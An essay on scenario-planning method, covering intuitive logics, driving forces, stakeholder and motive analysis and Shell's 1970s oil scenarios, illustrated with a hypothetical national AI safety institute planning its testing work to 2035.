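# Modeling actors' strategic choices in scenario storylines

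## How scenarios are built from driving forces

Scenario planning is a way for organisations to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with much confidence. A group writes several descriptions, called scenarios, of how the world might look in ten or twenty years and how it got there, then checks how the organisation's plans would fare in each. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) draws a common definition from the academic literature and finds less confusion there than scholars in the field tend to claim. It defines a scenario as a story about a possible and plausible future that deals with external forces and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. The storyline is the dated sequence of events, with their causes, that leads from the present to the scenario's end state.

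Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that the French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military took up scenario planning in the 1950s, and that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. They describe intuitive logics as the standard scenario method, a workshop method with roots in the work of Herman Kahn at RAND and Pierre Wack at Shell.

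Teams that use intuitive logics assign no probabilities to their scenarios. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, explain that the two other main schools, the French school La Prospective and Probabilistic Modified Trends, look for the most probable scenarios and rely on consultants who know the quantitative models involved. Van der Heijden, in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, defends leaving probabilities out by arguing that they have meaning only for events that belong to a set with known statistics, such as throws of a die or days of weather, whereas strategic questions are mostly about things that have never happened before. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, make the more modest and more defensible claim that for unique or rare events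 there are no past data against which to check a person's probabilities.

### The organisation and its surroundings

Scenario teams make scenarios for a focal organisation, which may be a firm, ministry or charity. The team usually consists of several of the organisation's senior managers and an outside facilitator. More ambitious projects add what practitioners call "remarkable people", outsiders whose expert knowledge or unconventional views can unsettle the managers' assumptions.

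*A decision-analysis-based framework for analyzing stakeholder behaviour in scenario planning* (Cairns, Goodwin and Wright, 2015) follows the management theorist R. Edward Freeman in defining an organisation's stakeholders broadly, as everyone who can affect its objectives or is affected by its pursuit of them. In a scenario, the stakeholders are likewise everyone who can affect the issue under study or is affected by it. An actor is a stakeholder that can choose between courses of action and so change the storyline. In climate policy, an oil company is both a stakeholder and an actor, while children not yet born are only stakeholders.

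Scenario planners also divide the organisation's surroundings into two layers, a distinction from a 1965 paper by the social scientists Fred Emery and Eric Trist. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) base their variant of scenario planning, the Oxford approach, on this distinction in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*. The nearer layer, the transactional environment, consists of the parties the organisation deals with, including customers, suppliers, competitors, investors and regulators. The organisation can bargain with them, lobby them or undercut them. The wider layer, the contextual environment, consists of factors the organisation cannot influence, such as demographic change, energy prices, geopolitical trends and the general state of technology. Scenario planners write about the wider layer first and then work out how changes there would transform the nearer one. As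 a result, a party can be a supplier in one scenario and a partner in another.

Suppose a mid-sized country's AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models, wants to plan its staff, computing budget and legal powers up to 2035. Its nearer environment contains the AI developers whose models it tests, the ministry that funds it and its sister institutes abroad. It can negotiate with a developer for early access to a model. It has little influence over relations between the United States and China or the price of chips, so these belong to its wider environment. The US government, however, partly shapes its own relations with China. The line between the two environments therefore depends on the focal organisation, and a team has to draw it before it can say which matters are driving forces and which are negotiable.

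### From a list of forces to four futures

The method has no official version. Wright and colleagues report that published versions have from five to fifteen or more steps. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) both describe a common eight-stage version in detail.

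In stage 1, the team agrees on the issue and a horizon year. The institute, for example, might ask how much testing of advanced AI it will have to do by 2035, and with what powers.

In Stage 2, participants look for driving forces, the political, economic, social, technological, ecological or legal factors that shape the issue. They first write them down alone, one to a sticky note, and then pool them. A good note describes something that can vary and leaves the direction open, such as how far older people take up social networks or how quickly IT systems become obsolete. The institute's notes would include the cost of computing power, investment in AI, the electricity supply, public reaction to accidents and trust between the large powers.

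In stage 3 the team groups the notes by cause and effect, drawing arrows from each force to the forces it influences until the notes form clusters that each lead to one result. In an example from Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, eight forces, including interest rates, land zoning, available funding and property developers' interest, lead to the level of growth in inner-city housing. At this point the cluster covers what drives housing growth, with no claim about whether growth will be high or low. The institute's team could connect chips, investment, electricity and new algorithms in a cluster named "speed of capability progress". Another cluster, "strength of international coordination", could connect trust between the powers, the severity of accidents and the technical means of checking what a foreign data centre is doing.

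In stage 4, the team defines two outcomes for each cluster at the horizon year. Teams are usually told to choose the most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. These can be numbers or contrasting descriptions. For speed of progress, the institute's fast outcome might be that AI systems do most of the work of AI research by 2035, and its slow outcome that the systems of 2035 are cheaper and more dependable versions of those of 2026. For coordination, the strong outcome could be a treaty with inspections, and the weak one no binding agreement.

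Advocates of the method expect the word "plausible" to encourage participants to consider a wider range of outcomes than "probable" would. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment that simulated the exercise. Participants assigned extreme values to the outcomes of clusters about either coronavirus or the United Kingdom housing market. Depending on the condition, they were asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" extremes. The values under "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis showed that participants understood the two words similarly. Only "surprising" produced more extreme values. The participants worked individually, whereas workshop teams reach answers through discussion, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Still, a team that follows the standard wording may well produce a narrower range of futures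 than it realizes.

In stage 5, the team ranks the clusters on a chart. As Cairns and colleagues describe it, participants first arrange all the clusters along the horizontal axis by their relative impact on the issue. They then move each cluster up or down according to how uncertain its outcome is, without changing the horizontal order. The two clusters that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty become Factor A and Factor B. The team keeps the other clusters for use in the storylines. A cluster with a large impact and a fairly certain outcome, such as the ageing of a population, can be included as a predetermined element, and lesser uncertainties can supply detail.

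Wright and Goodwin describe the clusters as largely independent of one another. The two AI factors are only partly independent. A treaty that caps the size of training runs would slow progress, and a frightening jump in capability might lead governments to negotiate. A team that thought either effect was very strong would have reason to choose a different second factor, because some of the four combinations would then be hard to believe.

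Stage 6 is the combination itself. Two outcomes for Factor A and two for Factor B give four pairs, A1/B1, A1/B2, A2/B1 and A2/B2, and each pair is the frame of one scenario. With speed of progress as Factor A and coordination as Factor B, the institute gets these four futures:

| | B1: strong coordination | B2: weak coordination |
|---|---|---|
| **A1: fast progress** | AI systems do most of the work of AI research by 2035, and inspectors from a treaty body watch over the largest data centres. | AI systems do most of the work of AI research by 2035, and rival states hurry them into their armed forces and hide the accidents. |
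| **A2: slow progress** | The systems of 2035 are cheaper, more dependable versions of those of 2026, and governments test them to one common standard. | The systems of 2035 are cheaper, more dependable versions of those of 2026, and firms sell them under dozens of national rules that contradict one another. |

The four scenarios need not run from best to worst. Cairns and colleagues point out that the two ends of a factor may differ in kind, one financial and the other environmental, or may both be good (fine and excellent) or both bad (poor and diabolical). In the AI example, slow progress is neither good nor bad in itself, because it gives the institute more time but might also make it lose its funding.

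In stage 7 the team adds short descriptors to each quadrant, describing what people do for work in that world, who holds the expertise and what worries are in the newspapers. In stage 8 the team, often split into sub-groups, turns the descriptors into storylines by working out the key events, their order and why one follows from another. A storyline for fast progress with weak coordination might begin in 2028, when a leading developer hands most of its engineering to its own AI systems. In 2029 talks on inspecting data centres collapse, and in 2031 two governments take control of their national developers and stop publishing test results.

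According to Wright and Goodwin, a finished scenario contains a description of the end state in the horizon year, an interpretation of current events and how their effects carry forward, and an internally consistent account of how those events lead to the end state. They add that a scenario this detailed has an infinitesimal chance of coming true exactly as written. Planners use it to test their strategies.

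### Testing strategies against the scenarios

So far the team has kept the organisation's own strategies out of the discussion. It now draws a second matrix, with the scenarios as columns and the strategic options as rows, including carrying on as before, and judges how each option would perform in each scenario. Wright and colleagues note that teams usually do this by putting ticks or crosses in the cells. An option that performs acceptably in every scenario is robust. One that does well in only one scenario and badly in the rest is fragile, and the team can redesign or drop it.

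The institute might compare two ways of getting models to test. It could sign voluntary access agreements with developers, which cost little and would probably last under strong coordination. They look fragile if progress is fast and coordination is weak, since a government that has taken over its developers may end the agreements. The institute could instead buy its own computing cluster and test whatever models are public. That is expensive, and much of the money would be wasted if progress is slow, but it depends less on anyone's goodwill.

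van der Heijden likens this stage to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. The strategy is the model and the scenarios are the test conditions. An aircraft has to climb, cruise, land and cope with crosswinds, so the designer runs the model through all of these, changes the design and runs it again. The comparison also makes sense of a rule of the basic method that can seem odd at first: the focal organisation is not an actor in its own scenarios. The aircraft is not part of the wind.

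In early 2016, about 25 executives from the engine maker Rolls-Royce met for a three-day workshop on the Oxford approach and developed three scenarios for 2040. Ramírez and colleagues, some of whom helped to run the programme, report that management then required every investment proposal to account for how each scenario would affect it, and rejected those that did not.

### The place of stakeholder analysis

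In the standard procedure, as Wright and Goodwin describe it, the team may add a separate step for stakeholders such as rivals, regulators and customers once it has its four scenarios. It asks what each stakeholder would do to preserve or enhance its own interests as a particular scenario unfolds. Practitioners regard this step as optional and as adding a degree of realism. Cairns and colleagues likewise say that scenario builders use it only when they consider the stakeholders' actions relevant.

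By convention, stakeholder analysis comes after the team has chosen its two factors and fixed their extreme outcomes, but nothing in the other stages requires this order. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns say that a team can bring it in at any point, as an exercise in seeing the situation from another party's position. In the usual order, the institute's planners would ask how AI developers and foreign governments might behave in a world of weak coordination only after they had written weak coordination into the scenario. The answers can add detail to the storyline, but its end state is already set. Wright and Goodwin want to change this order because they count human self-interest among the few near-certainties about the future.

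## The objection that scenarios leave out deliberate choice

Wright and Goodwin's argument about human self-interest starts from planners' inability to put reliable probabilities on events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, which took most people by surprise. Wright and Goodwin list eight things a planning method should do in such conditions, and one is to exploit whatever is certain, or nearly certain, about the future. Scenario teams already do this with predetermined elements, but the objection is that they do not do the same with motives.

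### The argument from near-certainties

Wright and Goodwin start from the premise that planners who cannot rely on probabilities should build on near-certainties, which few scenario planners would dispute. They add that human motivation and self-interest will be a key cause of whatever happens. They also hold that people readily see patterns in random events and invent causes for them, so a team writing a storyline needs some principle for deciding which causal links to allow. Finally, they assume that workshop participants can put themselves in another party's position well enough to say what it would do. If all this is true, a team should use motives in building its storylines, and adding them to finished scenarios for the sake of realism is too late.

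The premise about self-interest is nearly certain if it means only that motives will matter in 2035. It is much less certain if it means that we can predict what a given party will want by then, or which of its possible actions will seem to serve that want. A government that fears foreign AI systems might act in its own interest by hurrying to build better ones or by negotiating limits on everybody's. The premise also depends on how broadly "self-interest" is defined. If the term covers every aim a person can have, including a minister's wish to be remembered as a peacemaker, the premise is safe but rules nothing out. If it covers only money, security and power, the premise rules out a good deal, some of which will happen anyway.

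The assumption about workshop participants is also open to doubt. Wright and Goodwin admit that a party's interests may be subtler than they look from outside. They respond with evidence from role-play, but playing the role of a party is different from discussing one that is absent.

Even when motives do not single out one action, they help a team notice storylines in which a party acts against its evident interests for no stated reason. Suppose a draft has the leading AI developer handing its best model to its rivals in 2030. The team can ask why the developer would do this, and either find a reason, such as a court order or a very large payment, or cut the event. This check requires no forecast, and it works best before the team has settled the end states, because afterwards it is tempting to invent whatever motive the plot needs.

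Wright and Goodwin do not entirely avoid that temptation in their own worked example. A London taxi firm wants high short-term profits, and its owners believe that demand for taxis depends partly on how fast the underground trains run. The team asks what could dramatically change the speed of the trains. Cutting a 30-minute trip to under 20 minutes is implausible without new technology, but trips could easily take much longer if the authorities began searching passengers' bags after further terrorist attacks. The team then asks what the terrorists, the passengers and the London authorities want, what they can do, and how each would react to events and to the others.

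Here the actors' motives determine whether the bag searches happen at all. But the team began with the outcome, a large change in the firm's profits, and then looked for people who might bring it about. Wright and Goodwin recommend this "backward logic" because it leads planners to consider extremes they would otherwise miss. As a safeguard, they require participants who cannot make an extreme outcome plausible to stop and write down why.

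### What a theory of needs can predict

Wright and Goodwin base their account of motives on the work of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 arranged human needs in a hierarchy. People first seek food, water, sleep and sex. Once they have enough of these, they look for physical safety, then love and belonging, then the esteem of others, and finally self-actualisation, which means fulfilling their potential and seeking to know and understand.

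Wright and Goodwin use the hierarchy to answer a challenge from the writer Nassim Taleb. Taleb imagines a scholar in the forecasting department of a medieval university, who would have had to think of electricity, the atomic bomb, the internet and the aeroplane before he could predict the modern world. Wright and Goodwin reply that the general direction of technology is predictable even though specific inventions are not, because the scholar could at least have expected people to go on satisfying their needs. Electricity gives people warm, light homes, the internet gives them knowledge, and aeroplanes let them visit their families.

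Their list of examples includes mass immunisation, which meets the need for safety, but leaves out Taleb's atomic bomb, which is a harder case. One could say the bomb also met a need for safety, for the states that built it, while making nearly everyone else less safe. If the same need can lead to both vaccines and nuclear weapons, knowing the need gives a planner little idea of which to expect.

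They then apply the idea to a surprise, an unknown event that ends international air travel. Managers would still need to meet overseas colleagues face to face, and enterprising people would see an opportunity, so video conferencing would probably grow enormously and improve. The 2020 pandemic came close to this event, and meetings did move to video.

But Maslow's hierarchy contributes little to that correct prediction. A manager needs to see overseas colleagues because of her job, whatever her position in the hierarchy. The inference works because many people have an aim, have lost their usual way of achieving it, and have a substitute. It predicts that an activity will grow across millions of users, regardless of what any one of them decides, but it does not predict a particular actor's choice. An airline in the same story might ask for a subsidy, carry freight, invest in a video company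 or go bankrupt. Maslow's theory gives no reason to expect one of these over another, and it is about people, so it does not cover what an airline or a ministry needs.

Leaving out deliberate choice matters most when there are few actors, because the choices of three governments and half a dozen AI developers don't average out the way those of millions of travellers do.

Wright and Goodwin give a better example of reasoning from motives in the same article, in discussing why organisations fail to prevent foreseeable disasters. They ask whether airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before September 2001. The cost was immediate, the benefit was vague, and nobody gets credit for a disaster that did not happen. This reasoning points to a particular choice by a particular kind of actor because it starts from what the airline would pay and gain under each course of action, rather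 than from universal human needs.

### Purposes among the causes

In the standard procedure, participants draw arrows from one driving force to another. Cairns and Wright (2018), in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development*, observe that facilitators leave the word "cause" undefined and that participants often use the arrows loosely. An arrow might mean that one event triggers another, that the first only makes the second possible, or that somebody wants the second to happen.

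Derbyshire and Wright (2017) use Aristotle's four kinds of cause to sharpen this complaint in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*. They argue that teams using intuitive logics concentrate too heavily on efficient causes, the earlier events that bring about later ones. Wright and colleagues explain the other three. A material cause lies in what a thing is made of and can produce a sudden change of state, as when water freezes. A formal cause is a structure that helps or hinders action, such as a law or a strategic plan. A final cause is a purpose, which for scenario work they narrow to the motives of self-interested people and organisations with the power to act.

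The storyline for fast AI progress and weak coordination has talks on inspecting data centres collapse in 2029. Each kind of cause would lead the team to a different part of the explanation:

| Kind of cause | What the team looks for | A possible cause of the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | An earlier event that triggers the later one | A newspaper reveals that one side has been training a model in secret. |
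| Material | A change in the substance of the thing | New algorithms can run on small, scattered computers, so inspectors of large data centres would miss much of the work. |
| Formal | A law, plan or institution that allows or blocks action | The US Senate approves treaties only by a two-thirds majority, and the votes are not there. |
| Final | The purpose of someone with power to act | One government values its lead in AI more than it fears an accident. |

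A defender of the standard method could reply that motives, too, come before actions and cause them. A team can write "fear of falling behind" on a sticky note and draw an arrow from it to "government leaves the talks". This is true, so the objection is more about teams' habits than about the logic of the method.

But a purpose, unlike a trigger, leads an actor to try another route when the first is blocked. If the newspaper never publishes its story, the arrow from the story to the collapse disappears, but a government that wants to keep its lead will look for another reason to leave the talks, or stay and delay them. People can also react to the forecast itself. Wright and Goodwin mention that a forecast of an election victory may change how people vote and so turn out wrong.

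The four kinds of cause also affect one another. A government may want a treaty but fail to get one because its legislature will not ratify it. Wright and colleagues say that a team is more likely to find the important causes if it looks for each of the four kinds separately. This is reasonable as a claim about checklists, but they argue for it without comparing teams that did and did not use the four headings.

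MacKay and Tambeau's *A Structuration Approach to Scenario Praxis* (2013) covers formal causes more fully. As Wright and colleagues summarise it, MacKay and Tambeau regard enduring social structures, including cultural and economic systems, as the main determinants of what people do. These structures consist of rules and resources, which both constrain people and enable them to act. The approach is named after structuration theory in sociology, in which people's actions also reproduce or change the structures they live in.

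An argument that relies on motives alone is incomplete, because actors with the same motive can act differently. Two AI developers might both want to slow down while they test a dangerous model. One has years of cash and a charter that lets its board put safety before profit, while the other must release a product by the spring to satisfy its lenders. If a government responds by taking both firms into public ownership, it changes the rules for every later developer. A storyline therefore has to track both what actors want and what they are allowed and able to do, since all of these can change along the way.

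MacKay and Stoyanova (2016), in *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, drew on the social theory and the four causes in a scenario exercise about Scottish independence. The exercise was part of a research programme in which almost 40 academics studied the future of Scotland and the United Kingdom before the September 2014 referendum. The subject suits the approach because that future depended on a vote, and both governments helped set the rules for it.

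### Trends that nobody brings about

Energy policy researchers made a similar objection independently of the debate about Aristotle. *Review and Analysis of UK and International Low Carbon Energy Scenarios* (Hughes, Mers and Strachan, 2009) covered 21 studies of how countries might cut their carbon emissions. Some relied on broad social trends, some showed that a low-carbon energy system was technically feasible, and others ran quantitative models. Hughes and colleagues found that all three types paid too little attention to actors.

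In a typical storyline of this kind, a trend such as growing environmental concern is used both to explain why emissions fall and to make the fall believable, but the reader never learns who did what. Hughes and colleagues argue that such scenarios give no information about how anyone could bring about or avoid the outcome. Many of the studies also start from an emissions target for the whole energy system, although no real actor can simply "reduce the system's emissions". Taking the target as given can make success look inevitable and draw attention away from the difficult first steps.

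They also criticise how scenarios treat government. Scenario writers often explain a development by "strong" or "weak" policy, as though a government could adopt either at any time. In practice a government weighs what voters will accept, tries a modest measure, and may find that the result makes a bolder one possible. To describe that process, a scenario writer needs to say who the relevant parties are, what they want and how they influence one another.

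Hughes (2013), in *Towards improving the relevance of scenarios for public policy questions*, uses the criticism to build a framework with three levels: trends, actors and technical feasibility. The scenario writer moves back and forth between them as the story advances through time. Hughes wants to connect long-term goals to decisions that policymakers face soon, because an earlier review had found limited evidence that scenarios influenced public policy. One suggested reason was that scenarios looked much further ahead than policymakers do.

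The AI safety institute's scenarios might move between levels as follows. Two trends, investment in AI and public alarm about accidents, both rise. In 2028 two governments agree to hold talks because their voters want them. The team then turns to technical feasibility and finds that inspectors cannot yet tell from outside what a data centre is training, so neither government could check that the other was complying. The governments then have to choose between funding research on verification and letting the talks lapse. If they fund it, inspectors in 2031 have tools they would not otherwise have had, and the team continues from there. These steps determine whether coordination ends up strong or weak, whereas in the standard procedure the team would have chosen that outcome before writing any of them.

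Trends remain useful when the horizon is distant. *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) illustrates this by contrasting Herman Kahn's early and later work. Kahn's early scenarios of nuclear crises traced moves and counter-moves by known governments. From the late 1960s, he wrote about whole societies decades ahead and relied on long historical trends because he could no longer identify who would be acting.

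AI scenarios may reach this point sooner than their dates suggest. A team writing scenarios in 2017 for 2026 could not have named Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers, because it did not exist until 2021. A team writing scenarios in 2026 for 2035 can reason about today's governments and firms, but it should leave room for an important actor that does not exist yet.

### When an axis is really a decision

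The institute's second factor, strong or weak international coordination, is the result of a series of decisions. A treaty with inspections exists only if particular governments propose it, sign it, ratify it and let the inspectors in. The team has put the result of these decisions on an axis, where it looks like a condition of the world such as the price of chips, before asking who would make them.

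Weak coordination can come about in several ways. Governments might never propose a treaty. One might propose a treaty, and a rival might refuse because it is behind in AI and thinks limits would keep it there. Both might sign, but a legislature might refuse to ratify. Or both might ratify, and one might keep training models in secret. All four storylines belong in the same half of the matrix, but the institute would want to prepare for them differently. After a refusal, it could build a smaller inspection scheme with willing allies. If one party is cheating, the institute needs better ways to detect it. The early signs also differ. A hostile speech about "technological containment" points to refusal, while unexplained electricity use points to cheating.

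The hidden decisions also affect how the two axes relate. Rapid progress might frighten governments into a treaty, but it might equally persuade one of them that it is close to winning and doesn't need a treaty. The team cannot tell whether fast progress makes strong coordination more or less likely until it has considered what the governments want.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early scenario exercise at Shell Française, from about 1970, that had an axis of the same kind. One axis was whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce. The other was whether France would keep or liberalise its oil market rules, which favoured national companies and severely limited Shell's share. This was a choice for the French government, under some pressure from European Community policy. Wack found that combining these obvious uncertainties produced only simplistic, conflicting strategies.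 He complained that the team had listed uncertainties without coming to understand them, not that one axis was a decision. For the oil rules, though, understanding would have meant finding out what the French government stood to gain or lose from a change.

The simple axis covers every route to weak coordination, so the team does not have to base its scenario on a guess about one government. If the institute only wants to know how much computing equipment to buy, it may not need to know why the treaty failed. A rough test for whether the simple axis is enough is whether some identifiable party could settle the outcome by announcing it. The French government could have announced new oil rules, and two or three governments could announce a treaty on AI. No one could settle a birth rate this way, even though it results from millions of decisions. If an identifiable party could settle the outcome,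 the team should write down who would make the announcement and why before using the outcome as an axis.

### The organisation outside its own story

Defenders of intuitive logics can justify leaving out one actor, the focal organisation, because the scenarios serve as a wind tunnel for testing its strategies. If an institute wrote its own successful negotiations into a scenario, it would find that almost any strategy succeeded.

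This defence applies only to the focal organisation. It does not justify leaving out the choices of developers, rival governments or the public, which make up much of the environment in which the institute has to survive.

It also works better for some organisations than for others. Hughes and colleagues distinguish scenarios that help users protect themselves against events from scenarios that help users influence them. An institute with 200 staff can reasonably treat a US–Chinese treaty as an external condition. But the US government would help create that treaty by signing it, so for the government "strong coordination" partly describes its own policy. If a scenario leaves out the decision to sign, the government can't use it to learn what signing would achieve.

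Hughes and colleagues describe a third use of scenarios, which is to build consensus among parties who can bring about a result only by acting together. Hughes gives the Mont Fleur scenarios as an example. Between 1990 and 1994, as South Africa moved from apartheid to democracy, politicians, activists, academics and business people met to write stories about the country's next ten years. Adam Kahane, a former Shell planner, facilitated the discussions. The participants tried to agree on what would follow from particular combinations of events and decisions. Three of the four stories ended badly because of political or economic failures. In the fourth, "Flight of the Flamingos", an inclusive settlement and cautious economic policies led to long-term growth. The stories were about choices that people like the participants would have to make, so it made little sense to exclude those choices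 to keep the test neutral.

Even in testing strategies, the method helps less than its defenders suggest. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method*, identify three aims of scenario work in organisations: to understand how causes lead to a future, to challenge conventional thinking, and to improve decisions. They find a strong case that the method addresses the first two. Only one of the recent extensions they examined directly addressed decisions, by adding multi-attribute value analysis, a technique for comparing options on several objectives at once. They therefore call the term "scenario planning" a misnomer. Managers may still make better decisions after a scenario workshop, but if strategy testing is the reason for leaving the organisation out of the scenarios, one would expect the method to offer more help with that testing.

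### Shell and the oil producers

The strongest evidence against the objection is that Shell's planners, who did much to make the method famous, studied motives closely. Wack recounts that his team's first company-wide scenarios, in 1971, varied economic growth, government taxes on oil and the demand for other fuels. Top managers found the scenarios reasonable but did not know what to do with them. For the next set, the team began with the principal actors (oil producers, consumers and companies) and asked what each would want.

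The planners went through the producing countries one by one. Under every 1971 scenario, Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, and the number of years they could last at the current rate of production would fall quickly. The planners concluded that Iran would stop trying to expand production, push for higher prices and possibly pump less. They attributed this to national interest and saw no need to assume hostility to the West. Wack writes that they would have done the same in Iran's position.

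Saudi Arabia had a different reason to limit production. Oil companies expected it to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. In all but the low-growth scenario, its government would then earn more than it could usefully spend. The surplus would lose value in the bank through inflation and devaluation, unlike oil left in the ground.

The team then compared each country's reserves with its "absorptive capacity", its ability to spend oil income productively. No country had plenty of both. The countries with enough oil to meet growing world demand had no strong motive to pump it. Wack adds that demand might have grown as the optimistic scenario assumed if Saudi Arabia's reserves had belonged to Indonesia, which had a large population and a great need for funds.

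The team also used this analysis of motives to reject a storyline that did not make sense. In 1972 it gave managers a scenario in which oil remained plentiful, and set out the three "miracles" this would require. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil region at once. No war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to cope with it. And the producing countries would have to run down their only valuable resource to suit their customers. Wack says that the third miracle projected the values of consuming countries onto producers, and that even the most expansion-minded manager found it unconvincing.

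Wack's team expected a disruption in 1975, when a price agreement between companies and producers was due for renegotiation, but it came about two years earlier, with the oil embargo in the autumn of 1973. By Wack's own account, they did not know how high prices would go or how the various parties would react. According to a 2013 Harvard Business Review article, the planners had envisioned the oil crises "to some extent", and Shell's scenario planning was never really about prediction. Wack led the work and wrote his account twelve years after it succeeded, so he may have made the reasoning look tidier than it was.

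Hughes says the analysis was possible because Shell was studying one market over a fairly short period, with actors whose motives were easy to identify and which it could assume would stay the same. The team also used quantitative estimates of reserves and demand and, according to a history Hughes cites, role-played the main actors. Over longer periods, even the actors themselves can change. Shell's projections for Iran ran to 1985, but the 1979 revolution replaced the government whose interests the team had analysed.

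A government may also contain people who want different things. In his accounts of how a nuclear crisis might escalate, Kahn assumed that both sides would behave rationally, but Hughes notes that senior US generals such as Curtis LeMay held views that fitted this assumption poorly. Kahn conceded that a side that had not thought the matter through might attack cities without a rational reason.

The Shell case therefore supports Wright and Goodwin's proposal but weakens their criticism of the tradition as a whole. The planners analysed motives before they wrote the scenarios, as the proposal recommends, and this helped them see something that economic variables had not shown. The criticism applies to the later workshop procedure, in which stakeholder analysis became optional and moved to the end. Like the oil market of 1972, AI has a small number of powerful actors, but their motives are harder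 to infer than those of oil producers, which could be read from a table of reserves. Some AI actors have also changed their declared aims within a few years.

### Stories that become too convincing

Adding motives to scenarios also has a drawback. Wright and colleagues explain that people who imagine a sequence of events come to think it more likely than the probabilities of the separate events justify. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed this to the "simulation heuristic", a tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily one can imagine it. The effect is especially relevant when each event appears to cause the next.

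Suppose a storyline has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing may well conclude that the whole story is likely, even though it probably won't happen.

Adding a motive can make this worse. "The government leaves the talks in 2029 because its generals think they are a year ahead" cannot be more probable than "the government leaves the talks in 2029", because it describes only one way that could happen. Yet it sounds more believable because it gives a reason. Real evidence that the generals held this view would justify raising the estimate, but imagining that they do would not.

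The usual remedy for overconfidence in a single story is to write several scenarios, so that participants have more than one convincing chain of events in mind. This does less to correct a mistaken assumption that all the stories share. Wright and Goodwin report Healey and Hodgkinson's warning that imagining scenarios based on participants' existing beliefs can strengthen those beliefs. Assumptions about other people's motives seem especially prone to this. A team that assumes a foreign government wants supremacy in AI could write four different scenarios and have that government seek it in every one.

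Wright and Goodwin also recommend describing the future in general terms, for example by referring to more efficient car engines rather than a hydrogen engine. This advice conflicts with their proposal, because a team can analyse motives only if it knows whose they are. An institute planning for 2035 cannot work out the interests of "some large power" as Shell worked out those of Iran. It can instead keep the named actor and vary the motive. In one version of the 2029 storyline, the government leaves the talks because it believes it is ahead, and in another because it fears inspectors will discover how far behind it has fallen.

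## Identifying who has a stake, who has power and who loses

To analyse motives, a team first needs a list of the parties involved, and managers' lists tend to be too broad. Ackermann, Eden and McKiernan (2024), in *Stakeholders In Strategy Making*, studied how senior managers at five health care organisations in the United Kingdom and Australia began their strategy discussions. They asked each team what key issues it faced in making its strategy succeed, and collected more than 500 statements. Two-thirds of these mentioned a party that could act, although the question did not ask for one. But 35% of the mentions were of groups too broad to plan for, such as "patients", "customers" or "staff". "Staff", for example, includes both surgeons and nurses, who differ greatly in their power to resist a plan.

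Ackermann and colleagues advise managers to keep splitting a group as long as its parts need different handling. In a storyline, a group can be split as long as its parts would react differently to events. In the AI safety institute's scenarios, for example, a newspaper that publishes a leak about secret training runs could end a negotiation. A state broadcaster would probably suppress the same leak, and a trade magazine for chip buyers might never notice it. Instead of a single entry for "the media", the team needs separate entries for the newspaper and the broadcaster, and can leave the magazine out.

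### Power and interest

Splitting groups makes the list long, so the team also needs a way to sort it. A common tool is the power–interest matrix, which Mendelow introduced in 1981. The team judges whether each party has high or low power to support or block a course of action, and whether it takes a high or low interest in the matter. The institute's matrix for 2027 might look like this:

| | Low interest | High interest |
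|---|---|---|
| **High power** | Context setters: insurers that could refuse to cover data centres but have not considered it | Players: the leading AI developers and the ministries that regulate them |
| **Low power** | Bystanders: people who seldom use AI and do not follow the news about it | Subjects: translators who are losing work to AI systems |

*Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* gives managers the usual advice to cultivate the players, monitor the context setters and spend little effort on the bystanders. This suits an organisation that wants to get its own strategy adopted. A scenario team wants to know who could redirect the storyline, so context setters deserve more attention than they usually get. They already have the means to change events, and the team should ask what would motivate them to do so.

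Parties move between cells as a storyline unfolds. Suppose that in the future of fast progress and weak coordination, an AI system causes a costly failure at a bank in 2028. Insurers receive the claims and become players by refusing to cover any system without test results. The translators form an alliance with programmers and call-centre workers, and they become players too because by 2030 the alliance can swing a close election. When two governments take control of the companies in 2031, the developers' managers become subjects, because they care as much as before but no longer decide anything.

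Alliances like the translators' do occur. Ackermann and colleagues mention coalitions of small shareholders that have made energy companies take more account of climate change. A matrix drawn only at the start would miss such alliances. The team should draw one for each scenario and revise it whenever an event gives someone a new reason to care or a new means of acting.

Teams also need separate evidence for a party's power to act and its interest in acting, because they easily take one as proof of the other. An institute's staff may think so much about the ministry that controls their budget that they assume the ministry thinks as much about them, when the institute is one small line in its accounts. In the health care study, a manager said that nobody knew where the new health minister and the new government would take the organisation. Both had power over it, but the remark was not evidence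 that either had plans for it. A team that overlooks this will write storylines in which every great power acts on AI every year, although some of them will be busy with a war or an election.

The managers also underestimated how actively people might respond. They expected half of the stakeholders to do as they were told, a quarter to respond actively, and the remaining quarter to do either, depending on the strategy. These proportions are rough because the statements cover only the first 30 to 60 minutes of discussion, and the three researchers at first interpreted them so differently that each eventually coded only the organisations they had worked with. Still, people absorbed in their own plans could plausibly make this mistake, and it would be a serious one in a storyline.

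### The critical scenario method

In the matrix, "interest" means attention. People with a great deal at stake may pay no attention because they do not know what is coming, and they then fall among the matrix's bystanders. Ackermann and colleagues warn that executives may ignore these people.

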